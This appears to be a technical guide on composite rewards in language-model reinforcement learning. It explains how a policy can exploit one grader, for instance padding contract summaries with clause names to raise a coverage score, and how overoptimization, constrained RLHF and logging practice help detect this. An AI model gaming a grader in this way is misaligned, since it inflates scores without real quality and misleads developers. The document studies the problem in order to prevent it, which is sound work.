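# Diverging component scores in composite rewards: telling exploitation of one grader from a real trade-off

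## Composite rewards and what diverging component scores look like

A composite reward is a single training reward that combines several scores, usually as a weighted sum. Developers of language models use one when no single score captures everything they want. A good summary of a contract, for example, has to be accurate, but it also has to mention the clauses that matter and keep to the layout the client expects. Each score in the sum is a component of the reward, and the program or model that produces a component is its grader. (Papers also use the words verifier, judge and reward model for particular sorts of grader.)

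Component scores often stop moving together as training goes on. They diverge when one keeps rising while at least one other stalls or falls. The total may keep rising throughout, so someone who watches only the total will think the run is going well. That may be true, but the rising component score may also come from a grader that rewards worthless text. A faulty grader needs to be fixed, but if two goals really conflict, someone has to decide which matters more.

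### How a policy learns from a grader's score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Lambert (2026) describes the training loop in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy receives a prompt and samples a response, called a rollout. A grader gives the whole response one score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts. The score is the only information the algorithm has about the quality of the response. If a summary contains nine true sentences and one false one, the score covers all ten and does not identify the false one.

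Some graders are programs that check a mathematical answer or test whether a response follows a template. Others are reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response a person would prefer. Lambert thinks that even a reward model trained about as well as current tools allow is at best correlated with how useful the final model is.

A score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so most algorithms use the advantage, which is how far a rollout scored above or below its comparison group. The size of the advantage sets the size of the update, and its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely.

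Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, is a common way to calculate the advantage. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This step is group normalisation. For the $j$-th rollout in a group of $G$, with reward $R_j$,

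$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Many training runs also penalize drift from the starting model. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses written by the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular control of this kind as of 2026, though some recent work omits it from the objective, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning with tools.

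### Adding the components together

Developers use several graders because people want several things from a model. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists efficiency, safety, coherence and freedom from gender bias among the qualities that developers now try to train alongside accuracy. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2023) notes that human preferences have many facets, so developers increasingly combine simpler reward models that each capture one, though choosing the weights is difficult.

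If component $i$ has score $r_i$ and weight $w_i$, the composite reward is

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

The weights alone do not determine how much each component matters, because the components may have different ranges. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model to call external tools, rewarding it with a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. With equal weights, correctness could change the total by six points and format by only one. A run is easier to reason about when all its components range from 0 to 1, as in the example below.

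Now compare two checkpoints of the same run, which are saved copies of the policy at different steps. As long as the weights stay fixed, the change in the total is

$$\Delta R = \sum_i w_i r_i^{\text{later}} - \sum_i w_i r_i^{\text{earlier}} = \sum_i w_i \, \Delta r_i$$

So every change in the total splits exactly into one contribution per component. The same identity holds for averages over many prompts, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. (If the logged total already has the KL penalty subtracted, the penalty needs a term of its own or the contributions will not add up.) A component $k$ can fall while the total rises whenever the weighted gains elsewhere exceed the weighted loss:

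$$\sum_{i \neq k} w_i \, \Delta r_i > w_k \, |\Delta r_k|$$

Component scores can diverge even when the arithmetic and the software are correct. The weights determine how much gain in one component offsets a loss in another, and the optimizer can trade between them at that rate. Whoever picked the weights accepted this trade-off, probably without thinking of it as one. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and coverage has a weight of 0.3, a loss of 0.03 in accuracy lowers the composite by 0.015, and a gain of 0.05 in coverage raises it by the same amount.

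Plain GRPO also loses the trade-off between components before the update. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that a rollout's advantage depends on its component scores only through their weighted sum. Take two invented summaries of one contract, scored with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for coverage and 0.2 for format. Both have a perfect format score. The first has accuracy 0.9 and coverage 0.3, and the second has accuracy 0.6 and coverage 0.8. Both total 0.74, so they get the same advantage, and training encourages the less accurate one as much as the other. Group normalisation has further flaws with composite rewards, which Liu and colleagues try to fix by normalising each component separately.

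### Overoptimization, as first measured

Long before composite rewards became common in language-model training, researchers had noticed that a single proxy, meaning a score that stands in for the quality a developer cares about, can rise while that quality gets worse. Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher proxy score goes with higher real quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first careful measurements of reward model overoptimization. Such measurements had been too expensive, because tracking real quality through a run means paying people to judge a great many responses. The researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million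 to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model, which the policies never trained on.

The two curves start out together. The proxy score climbs and so does the gold score. Then the gold score flattens, peaks and falls while the proxy score goes on climbing. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a short formula fits the gold curve well:

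$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, measures how far training has moved the policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Past that distance, further training lowers the gold score. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so the gold score peaked later and reached higher values. More training data for the proxy also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

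The KL penalty did not prevent this in these experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. The question is still open, but it would be rash to treat a KL penalty as proof that a run is safe.

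These results come from GPT-3-era models in a single setting, with a model used in place of human judgement, and the researchers list both points as limitations. Later work has found the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained from models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They fitted a new law that includes the amount of preference data the proxy had, and they report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variation.

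The components of a composite reward measure different qualities, so a fall in accuracy is no direct evidence about whether the coverage score still tracks coverage. The gold model, by contrast, scored the same quality that the proxy was meant to predict. It would therefore be a mistake to read the rising component as the proxy curve and the falling one as the gold curve. Each component is itself a proxy, and an ordinary run has no gold curve for any of them. Moskovitz and colleagues found that each component has its own proxy point, the value beyond which raising it further lowers real quality.

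### An invented run

In this hypothetical run, a developer trains a model to summarise contracts using a composite reward with three components, each scored from 0 to 1. Accuracy (weight 0.5) measures whether the summary's statements are true of the contract. Coverage (weight 0.3) measures whether the summary deals with the important clauses. Format (weight 0.2) measures whether it follows the required layout. Every hundred steps, the developer has the current policy summarise the same 1,000 held-out contracts, which are not used in training, and averages each grader's scores.

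| Step (invented run) | Accuracy (0.5) | Coverage (0.3) | Format (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.520 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.746 |
| 300 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.764 |

Over the first hundred steps, all three component scores improve. Format has the smallest weight but contributes the most to the gain in the total (0.080 of 0.155), because the layout was quick to learn. By step 200, format has saturated and provides little signal, since almost every summary earns close to the full format score. Accuracy has slipped by 0.01, and most of the gain in the total comes from coverage.

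The last interval is the one to worry about. Accuracy falls by 0.07, coverage rises by 0.17 and format rises by 0.01, so

$$\Delta R = 0.5(-0.07) + 0.3(0.17) + 0.2(0.01) = -0.035 + 0.051 + 0.002 = +0.018$$

The total is highest at step 300, so a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best total will keep that one, even though its accuracy is lower than the model's before any training. Whether the total rises or falls between steps 200 and 300 also depends on the weights. If accuracy had a weight of a little over 0.60, and coverage and format split the rest in the same proportion as they do now, the total would have fallen between those steps with the same component scores.

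Using held-out contracts guards against overfitting, where a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. But the same graders score the held-out contracts, so if the coverage grader has a weakness that the model learned to exploit in training, the model could exploit it there too.

### Four causes that fit the same curves

Exploitation means raising a grader's score without improving the quality the grader is meant to measure. In the invented run, the coverage grader might give credit whenever a summary names a clause, even if the summary says nothing useful about it. The policy could then raise its coverage score from 0.75 to 0.92 by listing many clauses with a few careless words on each. Real coverage would not improve, and the careless words would lower the accuracy score.

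The coverage grader might also be sound. In neglect, every grader scores correctly, but the training signal favours one component, which causes another to stall or fall. Liu and colleagues report that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. They call this reward hacking, a term many people also use for exploitation. The distinction matters because under neglect the coverage gains are real and the grader needs no repair. A better training signal could have produced a policy with the same coverage and higher accuracy.

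But perhaps no such policy exists. In a trade-off, no available policy can keep the gain on one objective without the loss on another. If the layout limits each summary to a page, covering more clauses leaves less room for each one's conditions and exceptions, and some statements that were true in full become false when shortened. The developer would then have to decide how much accuracy the extra coverage is worth, and would probably want to revisit that 0.3.

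Measurement noise is sometimes the explanation. The policy samples its responses at random, a language-model grader may score the same text differently each time, and a different thousand contracts would give somewhat different averages. If each summary in the invented example either passes or fails on accuracy, the drop from 0.66 to 0.65 is ten contracts out of a thousand, which is too small a change to base a theory on. The later drop of 70 contracts is harder to attribute to noise.

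We can't tell from the curves alone which of these causes is at work. Exploitation and neglect differ in whether the summaries really cover more, but the table contains only the coverage grader's scores. To distinguish neglect from a trade-off, we would need to know what other policies could have achieved, and this run produced only one policy at each step. The causes can also occur together. For example, the coverage grader could be sound up to step 200 and exploitable after it, while accuracy and coverage also conflict a little.

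## Why a component stops tracking quality past a certain score

A grader can be useful over part of its score range and misleading over the rest. In the invented contract run, a rise in coverage from 0.40 to 0.55 would probably mean better summaries, since even a crude grader can tell whether a summary mentions the termination clause. A rise from 0.75 to 0.92 is harder to interpret, because coverage may by then have passed its proxy point, the score beyond which further gains hurt real quality. The term comes from *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback).

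A component may stop tracking quality past a certain score because it measures only part of what people want. At first, the policy can usually improve that part without harming the rest. Once those improvements run out, further gains may make something else worse, such as readability. If no component measures readability, this loss won't lower any component's score.

The other reason applies to learned graders. A reward model is most accurate on text that resembles its training data, and optimization moves the policy away from that text. Dai, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). They paired responses that policies wrote during training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts, then checked whether the proxy reward model and a gold model preferred the same response in each pair. Across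 three random seeds, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs when the responses stayed close to the language of the proxy's training data. When the responses contained tokens (words or pieces of words) that were very unlikely given that data, agreement fell to between 58% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Such responses also became more common as training went on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly explains that strong optimization can turn small flaws in a grader into systematic exploitation.

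### Finding the proxy points of two components

In a small experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog, given five utterances. Two graders compared the model's line with the one in the original transcript. METEOR, a machine translation metric, measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as informing, questioning or directing, and 0 otherwise.

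Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a stand-in for human ratings, built from six other automatic metrics. Three measure overlap with the original line (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2), and three measure the diversity of the text. They rescaled each metric to between 0 and 1 and gave the two groups equal weight. They explain in an appendix that they chose an evaluation score on which both components would show overoptimization, and that they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows what happens in training when components have proxy points, but it doesn't measure how often they have them in practice.

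To find each component's proxy point, they trained policies on METEOR alone or on intent alone, with no KL penalty. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They then plotted the evaluation score against the component score, averaged over five random seeds. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, and the proxy point was the component score at which it peaked. METEOR is a fixed formula with no training data, so it must stop tracking quality because of what it leaves out. The intent classifier could also leave things out, and it could be unreliable on text unlike its training data.

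Training a policy on METEOR alone may still change its intent score, because the two components are correlated. The researchers therefore pooled the measurements from all these runs and fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface that predicts the evaluation score from both component scores. They used the surface only where they had enough data. Its highest point is a joint proxy point, which differed from the pair of values they had found separately. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

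Some calculus shows why correlation matters. Let $q(x, y)$ be real quality as a function of two component scores, and suppose that training on $x$ alone drags the other score along a path $y = g(x)$. Quality along that path peaks where

$$\frac{dq}{dx} = \frac{\partial q}{\partial x} + g'(x)\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial y} = 0$$

whereas at the joint maximum both partial derivatives are zero. Take an invented case with $q = 1 - (x - 0.8)^2 - (y - 0.6)^2$, so that the best scores are 0.8 and 0.6. If $y$ never moves, a run that trains on $x$ alone finds the peak at $x = 0.8$. If $y$ rises in step with $x$, so that $y = x$, quality starts to fall at $x = 0.7$, because by then $y$ is already past its own limit. Someone who looked only at $x$ would set its threshold too low.

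The joint estimate also has a weakness, because its maximum is a point on the fitted surface that no individual run reached. But it doesn't need much data. The researchers measured the evaluation score 20 times per run, and when they refitted the surface with only 5 per run, it kept its basic shape and its peak stayed in the same region.

### How thresholds become changing weights

Once they had the thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues trained the policy to minimize drift from the starting model, on condition that each component reaches its threshold. Most runs instead maximize the components and penalize drift. Moskovitz and colleagues took from Gao and colleagues the idea that KL divergence, which measures this drift, is a resource that a policy uses up to gain reward.

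Let $v_i$ be the average score of component $i$ under the current policy, $\theta_i$ its threshold, and $v_0$ the negative of the KL divergence from the starting model. The problem is

$$\max_\pi \; v_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i \geq \theta_i \text{ for every } i$$

The standard way to handle such constraints is to fold them into the objective. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_i \geq 0$, which acts as a price on falling short, and together they form the Lagrangian

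$$L(\pi, \mu) = v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i (v_i - \theta_i)$$

Training then looks for the policy that maximizes $L$ and the multipliers that minimize it. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\mu_i$ is $v_i - \theta_i$, so a step downhill changes the multiplier in proportion to $\theta_i - v_i$, the shortfall:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier grows while the component is below its threshold and shrinks once it is above.

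To see what this does to the policy, rearrange the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \mu) = \Bigl(v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i v_i\Bigr) - \sum_i \mu_i \theta_i$$

The last sum doesn't depend on the policy, so between multiplier updates the policy trains on an ordinary composite reward in which component $i$ has weight $\mu_i$. The developer chooses the thresholds instead of the weights.

Suppose the developer of the invented contract run had treated the weight on coverage as a multiplier, starting at 0.3, with a threshold of 0.75 and a step size of 0.5. At a coverage score of 0.92, each update would change the weight by $0.5 \times (0.75 - 0.92) = -0.085$. If the score stayed there, the weight would fall to 0.215, 0.130 and 0.045, then reach zero on the fourth update. Higher coverage would then no longer raise the reward, whereas under the original fixed weights it kept raising the reward at the same rate.

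Many PPO runs already adjust one weight like this: they raise the KL penalty coefficient when the policy's KL divergence exceeds a target and lower it when the divergence is below the target. The coefficient behaves as a Lagrange multiplier, with the target as the constraint's threshold.

The textbook version was unstable in practice, so the researchers made several changes. They squashed the multipliers into a fixed range so that no weight could grow without limit. They gave the multiplier updates very little momentum, because otherwise a weight stayed high too long after its component reached the threshold. They calculated the shortfall from the rewards the policy received rather than from the algorithm's estimates of future reward, which are poor early in training.

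### Five ways to train against two graders

The main comparison had five methods, each with five seeds and 128,000 training steps.

| Method | What the policy optimizes | What happens to a component above its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A weighted sum of the components, with fixed weights and a KL penalty | The reward keeps paying for more |
| PPO-SAT | The squared distance of each component from its threshold, with fixed weights | The reward pulls it back, but someone still has to choose the weights |
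| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model, with each component at or above its threshold | Its weight drops towards zero |
| All-PPO | The weighted sum, with each component at or below its threshold and a limit on drift | The constraint pushes it down while the main objective pushes it up |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model, with each component exactly at its threshold | Its weight turns negative and pushes it down |

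μ-PPO and ξ-PPO differ only in the constraint. The inequality in μ-PPO rules out scores that are too low but allows scores that are too high. Once intent passed 0.48, the method could stop rewarding it, but it had no means of penalizing it. Updates that raise one component can carry a correlated one up with them, and the intent score did continue to climb past its proxy point. In ξ-PPO the constraint is an equality, so the multiplier may be negative, and both components settled near their thresholds.

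μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The researchers suspect that μ-PPO finished lower because of the drift in intent. PPO and PPO-SAT scored lower even though each used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. All-PPO also did worse than the other two constrained methods. Its objective maximizes each component while its constraints limit the same components, and its multipliers oscillated during training.

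Moskovitz and colleagues then tested whether the exact thresholds mattered. With thresholds 10% lower, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the policy met the easier targets early and could go back to reducing drift, but the score levelled off at a lower value. With thresholds 10% higher, training pushed the components beyond the point where they were useful, and the result was again worse. For METEOR, 10% is only about 0.02, so even small errors in the threshold matter. Thresholds set at joint proxy points also gave better results than those from single-component runs.

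Another problem with fixed weights is that developers tune them for a run of a particular length. When the researchers trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times the length they had tuned for, ξ-PPO held up better. But in one of its three runs, METEOR fell below its threshold after about twice the normal training time, and the evaluation score dropped with it.

The paper's last method searches for the thresholds during a single run instead of ten. It uses the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which needs only measurements of a function and not its gradient. With two components, the search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. It drops the worst pair, tries a new one on the far side of the other two, and contracts the triangle if that doesn't help. To test a pair, the researchers use ξ-PPO to steer the policy to those thresholds, then measure the evaluation score there. One search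 took 256,000 steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten ordinary runs, and ended with strong evaluation scores.

The results for the single-run search look less secure than the others. In one run, the search settled on a local maximum and missed the best point on the surface. The researchers acknowledge that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the starting triangle may already have contained a decent pair. They also tried three components by adding BLEU to the reward, and the search beat PPO with a third of the total training steps. But according to the appendix, BLEU is one of the six metrics in the evaluation score, so the reward and the evaluation overlapped in that test.

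### Passing a proxy point without any component falling

The μ-PPO runs show that component curves alone can hide a problem. Intent went past its proxy point while METEOR stayed at or above its own threshold, so a developer with only those two curves would have seen one component climbing and the other holding steady at a good level. Only the evaluation score revealed a loss, and it was small.

So a fall in one component is not a reliable sign that another has passed its proxy point. In the invented run, accuracy fell by only 0.01 between steps 100 and 200, while coverage rose from 0.55 to 0.75. Coverage may have passed its proxy point in that interval. It may also have still been below its proxy point at 0.92, in which case the loss of accuracy had another cause. The three scores can't be used to locate the proxy point, because they all come from the graders whose proxy points are in question.

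Some outside measure of quality is therefore necessary. Moskovitz and colleagues list this need as a weakness of every method they tried, and suggest pausing training occasionally to ask human raters or another AI model. Quality doesn't have to be measured continuously, since five measurements per run were enough to recover the basic shape of their surface.

Early stopping does not avoid the problem either, because the components of a composite reward reach their limits at different times. It makes sense for a single reward model, whose proxy curve has one peak. With several components, any stopping point leaves some undertrained, pushes others past their limits, or both.

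### How much weight the experiment can bear

GPT-2 was already an old model when the paper came out, and the results come from one dataset, mostly with two components. I think the lack of human ratings is the more serious limitation, because the evaluation score is sometimes high for bad text. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a patient describes a sore throat, a headache and weakness, and the doctor proposes an examination. In the original transcript, the patient agrees. The μ-PPO policy instead generated a line asking what was wrong with the other person's food, which scored 0.67, one of the higher evaluation scores among the sample outputs.

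The researchers also used the evaluation score both to find the thresholds and to compare the methods. The comparison is reasonably fair because they tuned PPO's weights with a similar number of runs, but the final scores may be too high for all the methods tuned this way.

Human ratings would remove some of these doubts but not all. Gao and colleagues point out that there is also a gap between the labels people give and what they really want, for instance when a rater picks an answer that only appears to be what they were after. Their experiments used a gold model in place of people, so they left that gap out. A proxy point therefore always depends on the measure of quality used to locate it. If lawyers rated the contract summaries for readability and clients rated them for usefulness, the two groups could well put the limit on coverage in different places.

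### What later work did with the method

Dai and colleagues used ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own method, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a single learned reward model. They set the threshold as the original paper describes, by training PPO several times and noting where the gold score began to fall, and they used the most cautious value. The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change.

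I think the most important qualification to the idea of a proxy point is that a policy can change what it writes while its score stays the same, and the new text may be better or worse. Quality may peak at a score of 0.48 in one run but not in another that reaches 0.48 by a different route. Quality can also change within a single run if the policy stays at 0.48 for another 100,000 steps. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins.

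They also found the method unstable, with response lengths that varied unpredictably during training. These results call for some caution because they were promoting a competing method. They had also replaced the original squashing function with simple clipping, because their runs had too few steps for the multipliers to adjust otherwise. And because the experiment used only one reward model, it didn't test how the method balances several components, the problem it was meant to solve. None of these caveats accounts for the changing gold score, though.

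*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine existing ways to combine rewards, including a Lagrangian method that keeps the multipliers but drops the proxy points, adjusting the weights during training. The models were trained on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy under the Lagrangian method still fell at least 0.10 below its peak. On one of them, its final accuracy of about 0.44 was among the best of the methods, but its responses were three to four times as long as those from the paper's own method. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same Lagrangian method improved all three components. Adjusting the weights can help, but whether it prevents a decline seems to depend heavily on the model.

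The original experiments used PPO, but many current runs use GRPO. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts the multipliers to GRPO by making the weights on the main reward and the constraints add up to one. A badly violated constraint can then dominate the update without increasing the total weight. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the reward differently for each prompt, so that the average update no longer follows the gradient of the Lagrangian. This division is worth checking when adding multipliers to an existing GRPO run, because the logged weights may differ from the weights the policy effectively trains on.

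Instability has drawn the most theoretical attention. While a component is short of its threshold, its multiplier keeps growing. By the time the score arrives, the weight is high and the score overshoots, so the weight starts to fall, often too far. The simplest example is a game in which one player chooses $x$ to maximize the product $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time,

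$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \alpha x$$

then $x^2 + y^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha^2$ at every step. The players circle the solution and slowly spiral away from it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a start at distance 1, they are about 1.6 away after 100 steps.

When training adjusts a component's weight with a Lagrange multiplier, the classical guarantees cover only the average policy over all the steps, but developers deploy the last one. Moskovitz and colleagues saw component scores oscillate in their own runs. They warn that thresholds in the middle of a component's range make the oscillations worse and that averaging several runs can hide them. An oscillating score may therefore come from the multiplier, which is worth checking in the individual runs before suspecting the grader.

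Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, analyse a remedy that the earlier paper suggested as future work. Before each real update, the algorithm makes a trial update of the policy and the multipliers, then uses the trial values to correct the real step, which damps the circling. They prove that the last policy converges to the solution if the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over responses, the rewards are bounded, the starting model gives every response some probability, and at least one policy satisfies all the constraints with some margin. Real policies are neural networks, which can't represent every distribution, so for them the proof shows convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the estimation error and on how well the network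 can approximate the ideal policy. The theorem takes the thresholds as given, so it doesn't protect against a threshold that a developer has set too high.

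## Record every component separately during training

At step 300 of the invented contract run, the total is 0.764. Scores of 0.68 for accuracy, 0.76 for coverage and 0.98 for format would give the same total, with no component lower than at step 200. The total alone doesn't determine the component scores, so the training code has to save them before adding them up.

### What to log at each checkpoint

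- The mean of each component, on training prompts and on held-out prompts. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to its hosted training service, warns that training means from different steps are not directly comparable, because each step uses different prompts. The held-out mean is therefore the better one to plot. If a component rises on training prompts and falls on held-out ones, the policy is probably overfitting.
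- Each component's weighted contribution to the total, $w_i r_i$. The contributions should add up to the logged total. If they don't, the log is missing a term or someone has changed a weight.
- Each component's average spread within a group of rollouts. This is the standard deviation of the component over the rollouts for one prompt, averaged over prompts. The spread over a whole batch is a different number, because it also includes the differences between easy and hard prompts. The within-group figure helps to show which component is driving the updates.
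- The share of rollouts at the component's maximum, and the share at its minimum. A mean format score of 0.98 could mean that 98 summaries in 100 are perfect and two score zero, or that every summary loses a little. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* explains, there is nothing to learn from a set of answers that all get the minimum or maximum score.
- The correlation between components. AWS's *Running evaluations and interpreting results*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends this as a way to spot trade-offs. It is best to subtract each prompt's mean first. Simple contracts tend to score well on everything, which can produce a positive correlation across the batch even if, for any one contract, the summaries that cover more are less accurate.
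- The full text of the outputs for a fixed set of prompts, with every component score attached.

Someone has to read those outputs. *Monitor Training*, from the fine-tuning host Fireworks AI, suggests inspecting 5 to 10 random rollouts every few epochs (passes through the training data) and checking that the high-scoring ones are good. A sample that small will catch a common fault but may well miss a rarer one. If 5% of summaries contain an exploit, a random ten will include at least one of them about 40% of the time, and a random fifty about 92%. A reader with time for only ten would do better to pick the summaries whose coverage score has risen most since the last checkpoint. Because the prompts are fixed, the reader can compare the old and new summaries of each contract side by side.

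It also helps to log how often each grader fails. If the training code counts a failed call as zero, a grader that times out on 5% of summaries would lower the accuracy score from 0.65 to about 0.62 with no change in the summaries. Response length is easy to record too, and a sudden change in it means the policy's behaviour has changed.

Logs from GRPO runs may contain two KL figures that are easy to confuse. Fireworks AI's *RFT parameters reference* explains that `ppo_kl` compares the policy with its previous version and normally stays near zero if the run makes one update per batch of rollouts. `ref_kld` measures drift from the starting model, and some training recipes don't log it by default.

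### What hosted services show

In hosted reinforcement fine-tuning, a provider runs the training loop on its own machines, and the customer supplies the prompts and the reward. The customer can see only what the service exposes.

OpenAI's service has a built-in format for composite rewards, called a multi-grader. It contains a set of named graders and a formula, `calculate_output`, that combines their scores. OpenAI allows several kinds of grader inside it, including exact string comparison, text similarity, a Python script and a language model that assigns a score. For the invented run, the outline would be:

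```json
{
  "type": "multi",
  "graders": {
    "accuracy": { ... },
    "coverage": { ... },
    "format": { ... }
  },
  "calculate_output": "0.5 * accuracy + 0.3 * coverage + 0.2 * format"
}
```

A developer would also edit the formula to change how the components combine later. OpenAI's example trains a model to answer questions about a company's security policy. One grader checks whether the verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") matches the reference, a separate model scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and each counts for half of the total.

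During a run, OpenAI reports the training and validation means for each grader in the job's event log and in a separate graph on the dashboard, below the overall reward. The guide recommends using them to notice when a model overfits to one grader.

OpenAI saves a checkpoint at each validation step but keeps only the three with the highest total validation reward. In the invented run, the third checkpoint to score above 0.675 would displace step 100, the most accurate checkpoint. A developer can avoid this by pausing the job at a chosen step, which produces a model that can be sampled like any other.

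But few people can still use the service. OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July it has also turned away organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else. Reinforcement fine-tuning also supported only one base model, o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so even eligible customers may have no model left to train. The saved prompts, responses and grader outputs from old runs are in OpenAI's Evals product, which is due to close on 30 November 2026, so anyone who wants to examine an old run should export its records soon.

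On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using and customising models, the customer's own code calculates the whole reward. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, this code is a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. It receives each response and returns a total, `aggregate_reward_score`, and a list of named scores. But AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026) lists only reward statistics, the margin between good and bad responses, loss and accuracy as console metrics, with no separate curve for each named score.

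The simplest remedy is to have the function log every component score as it runs. The input that AWS documents doesn't include the training step, so the log entries need timestamps. It does include any metadata the customer attached to the prompt, which is a good place for a prompt number and a label for held-out data. Bedrock customers can also list and sample intermediate checkpoints, as AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* describes. In February, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced support for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen models.

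AWS offers a second way to train its own Nova models, through its machine learning platform, SageMaker. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, written while the service was in beta, says that it doesn't support validation data during training and tells customers to run separate evaluation jobs. The output of those jobs partly makes up for this, because it contains the total and every named score for each response, which is more detail than a graph of averages. Customers can also mark a score as a "Metric" rather than a "Reward", so that it is recorded but not used in training.

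Fireworks AI accepts new jobs with a customer-written evaluator. Its dashboard plots the mean reward and lets the customer open any rollout to read the response, its single score and any reasoning the evaluator returned. The customer could probably put the component scores in that reasoning text. The dashboard doesn't show KL divergence, the distribution of advantages or how many groups the service dropped because all their rollouts scored the same, though the customer can infer some of this from the downloadable traces. For anything more, Fireworks AI recommends its Training API, where the customer controls the training loop in Python and can log any metric.

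Fireworks AI describes an upward reward curve as a sign that the model is learning and improving, and lists reward hacking as a possible cause of sudden drops in reward. This advice is risky for a composite reward because exploitation often raises the total too.

### Re-scoring checkpoints when only the total is available

If the service reports only a total, the developer can rebuild the component curves from saved checkpoints:

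1. Choose a fixed set of held-out prompts and have every checkpoint answer them, with the same temperature and length limit each time.
2. Save the responses and run each grader on them separately, outside the training service.
3. Apply the weights and compare the result with the total that the service reported on the same prompts. A large gap suggests that the graders, the weights or the sampling settings differ from those used in training.

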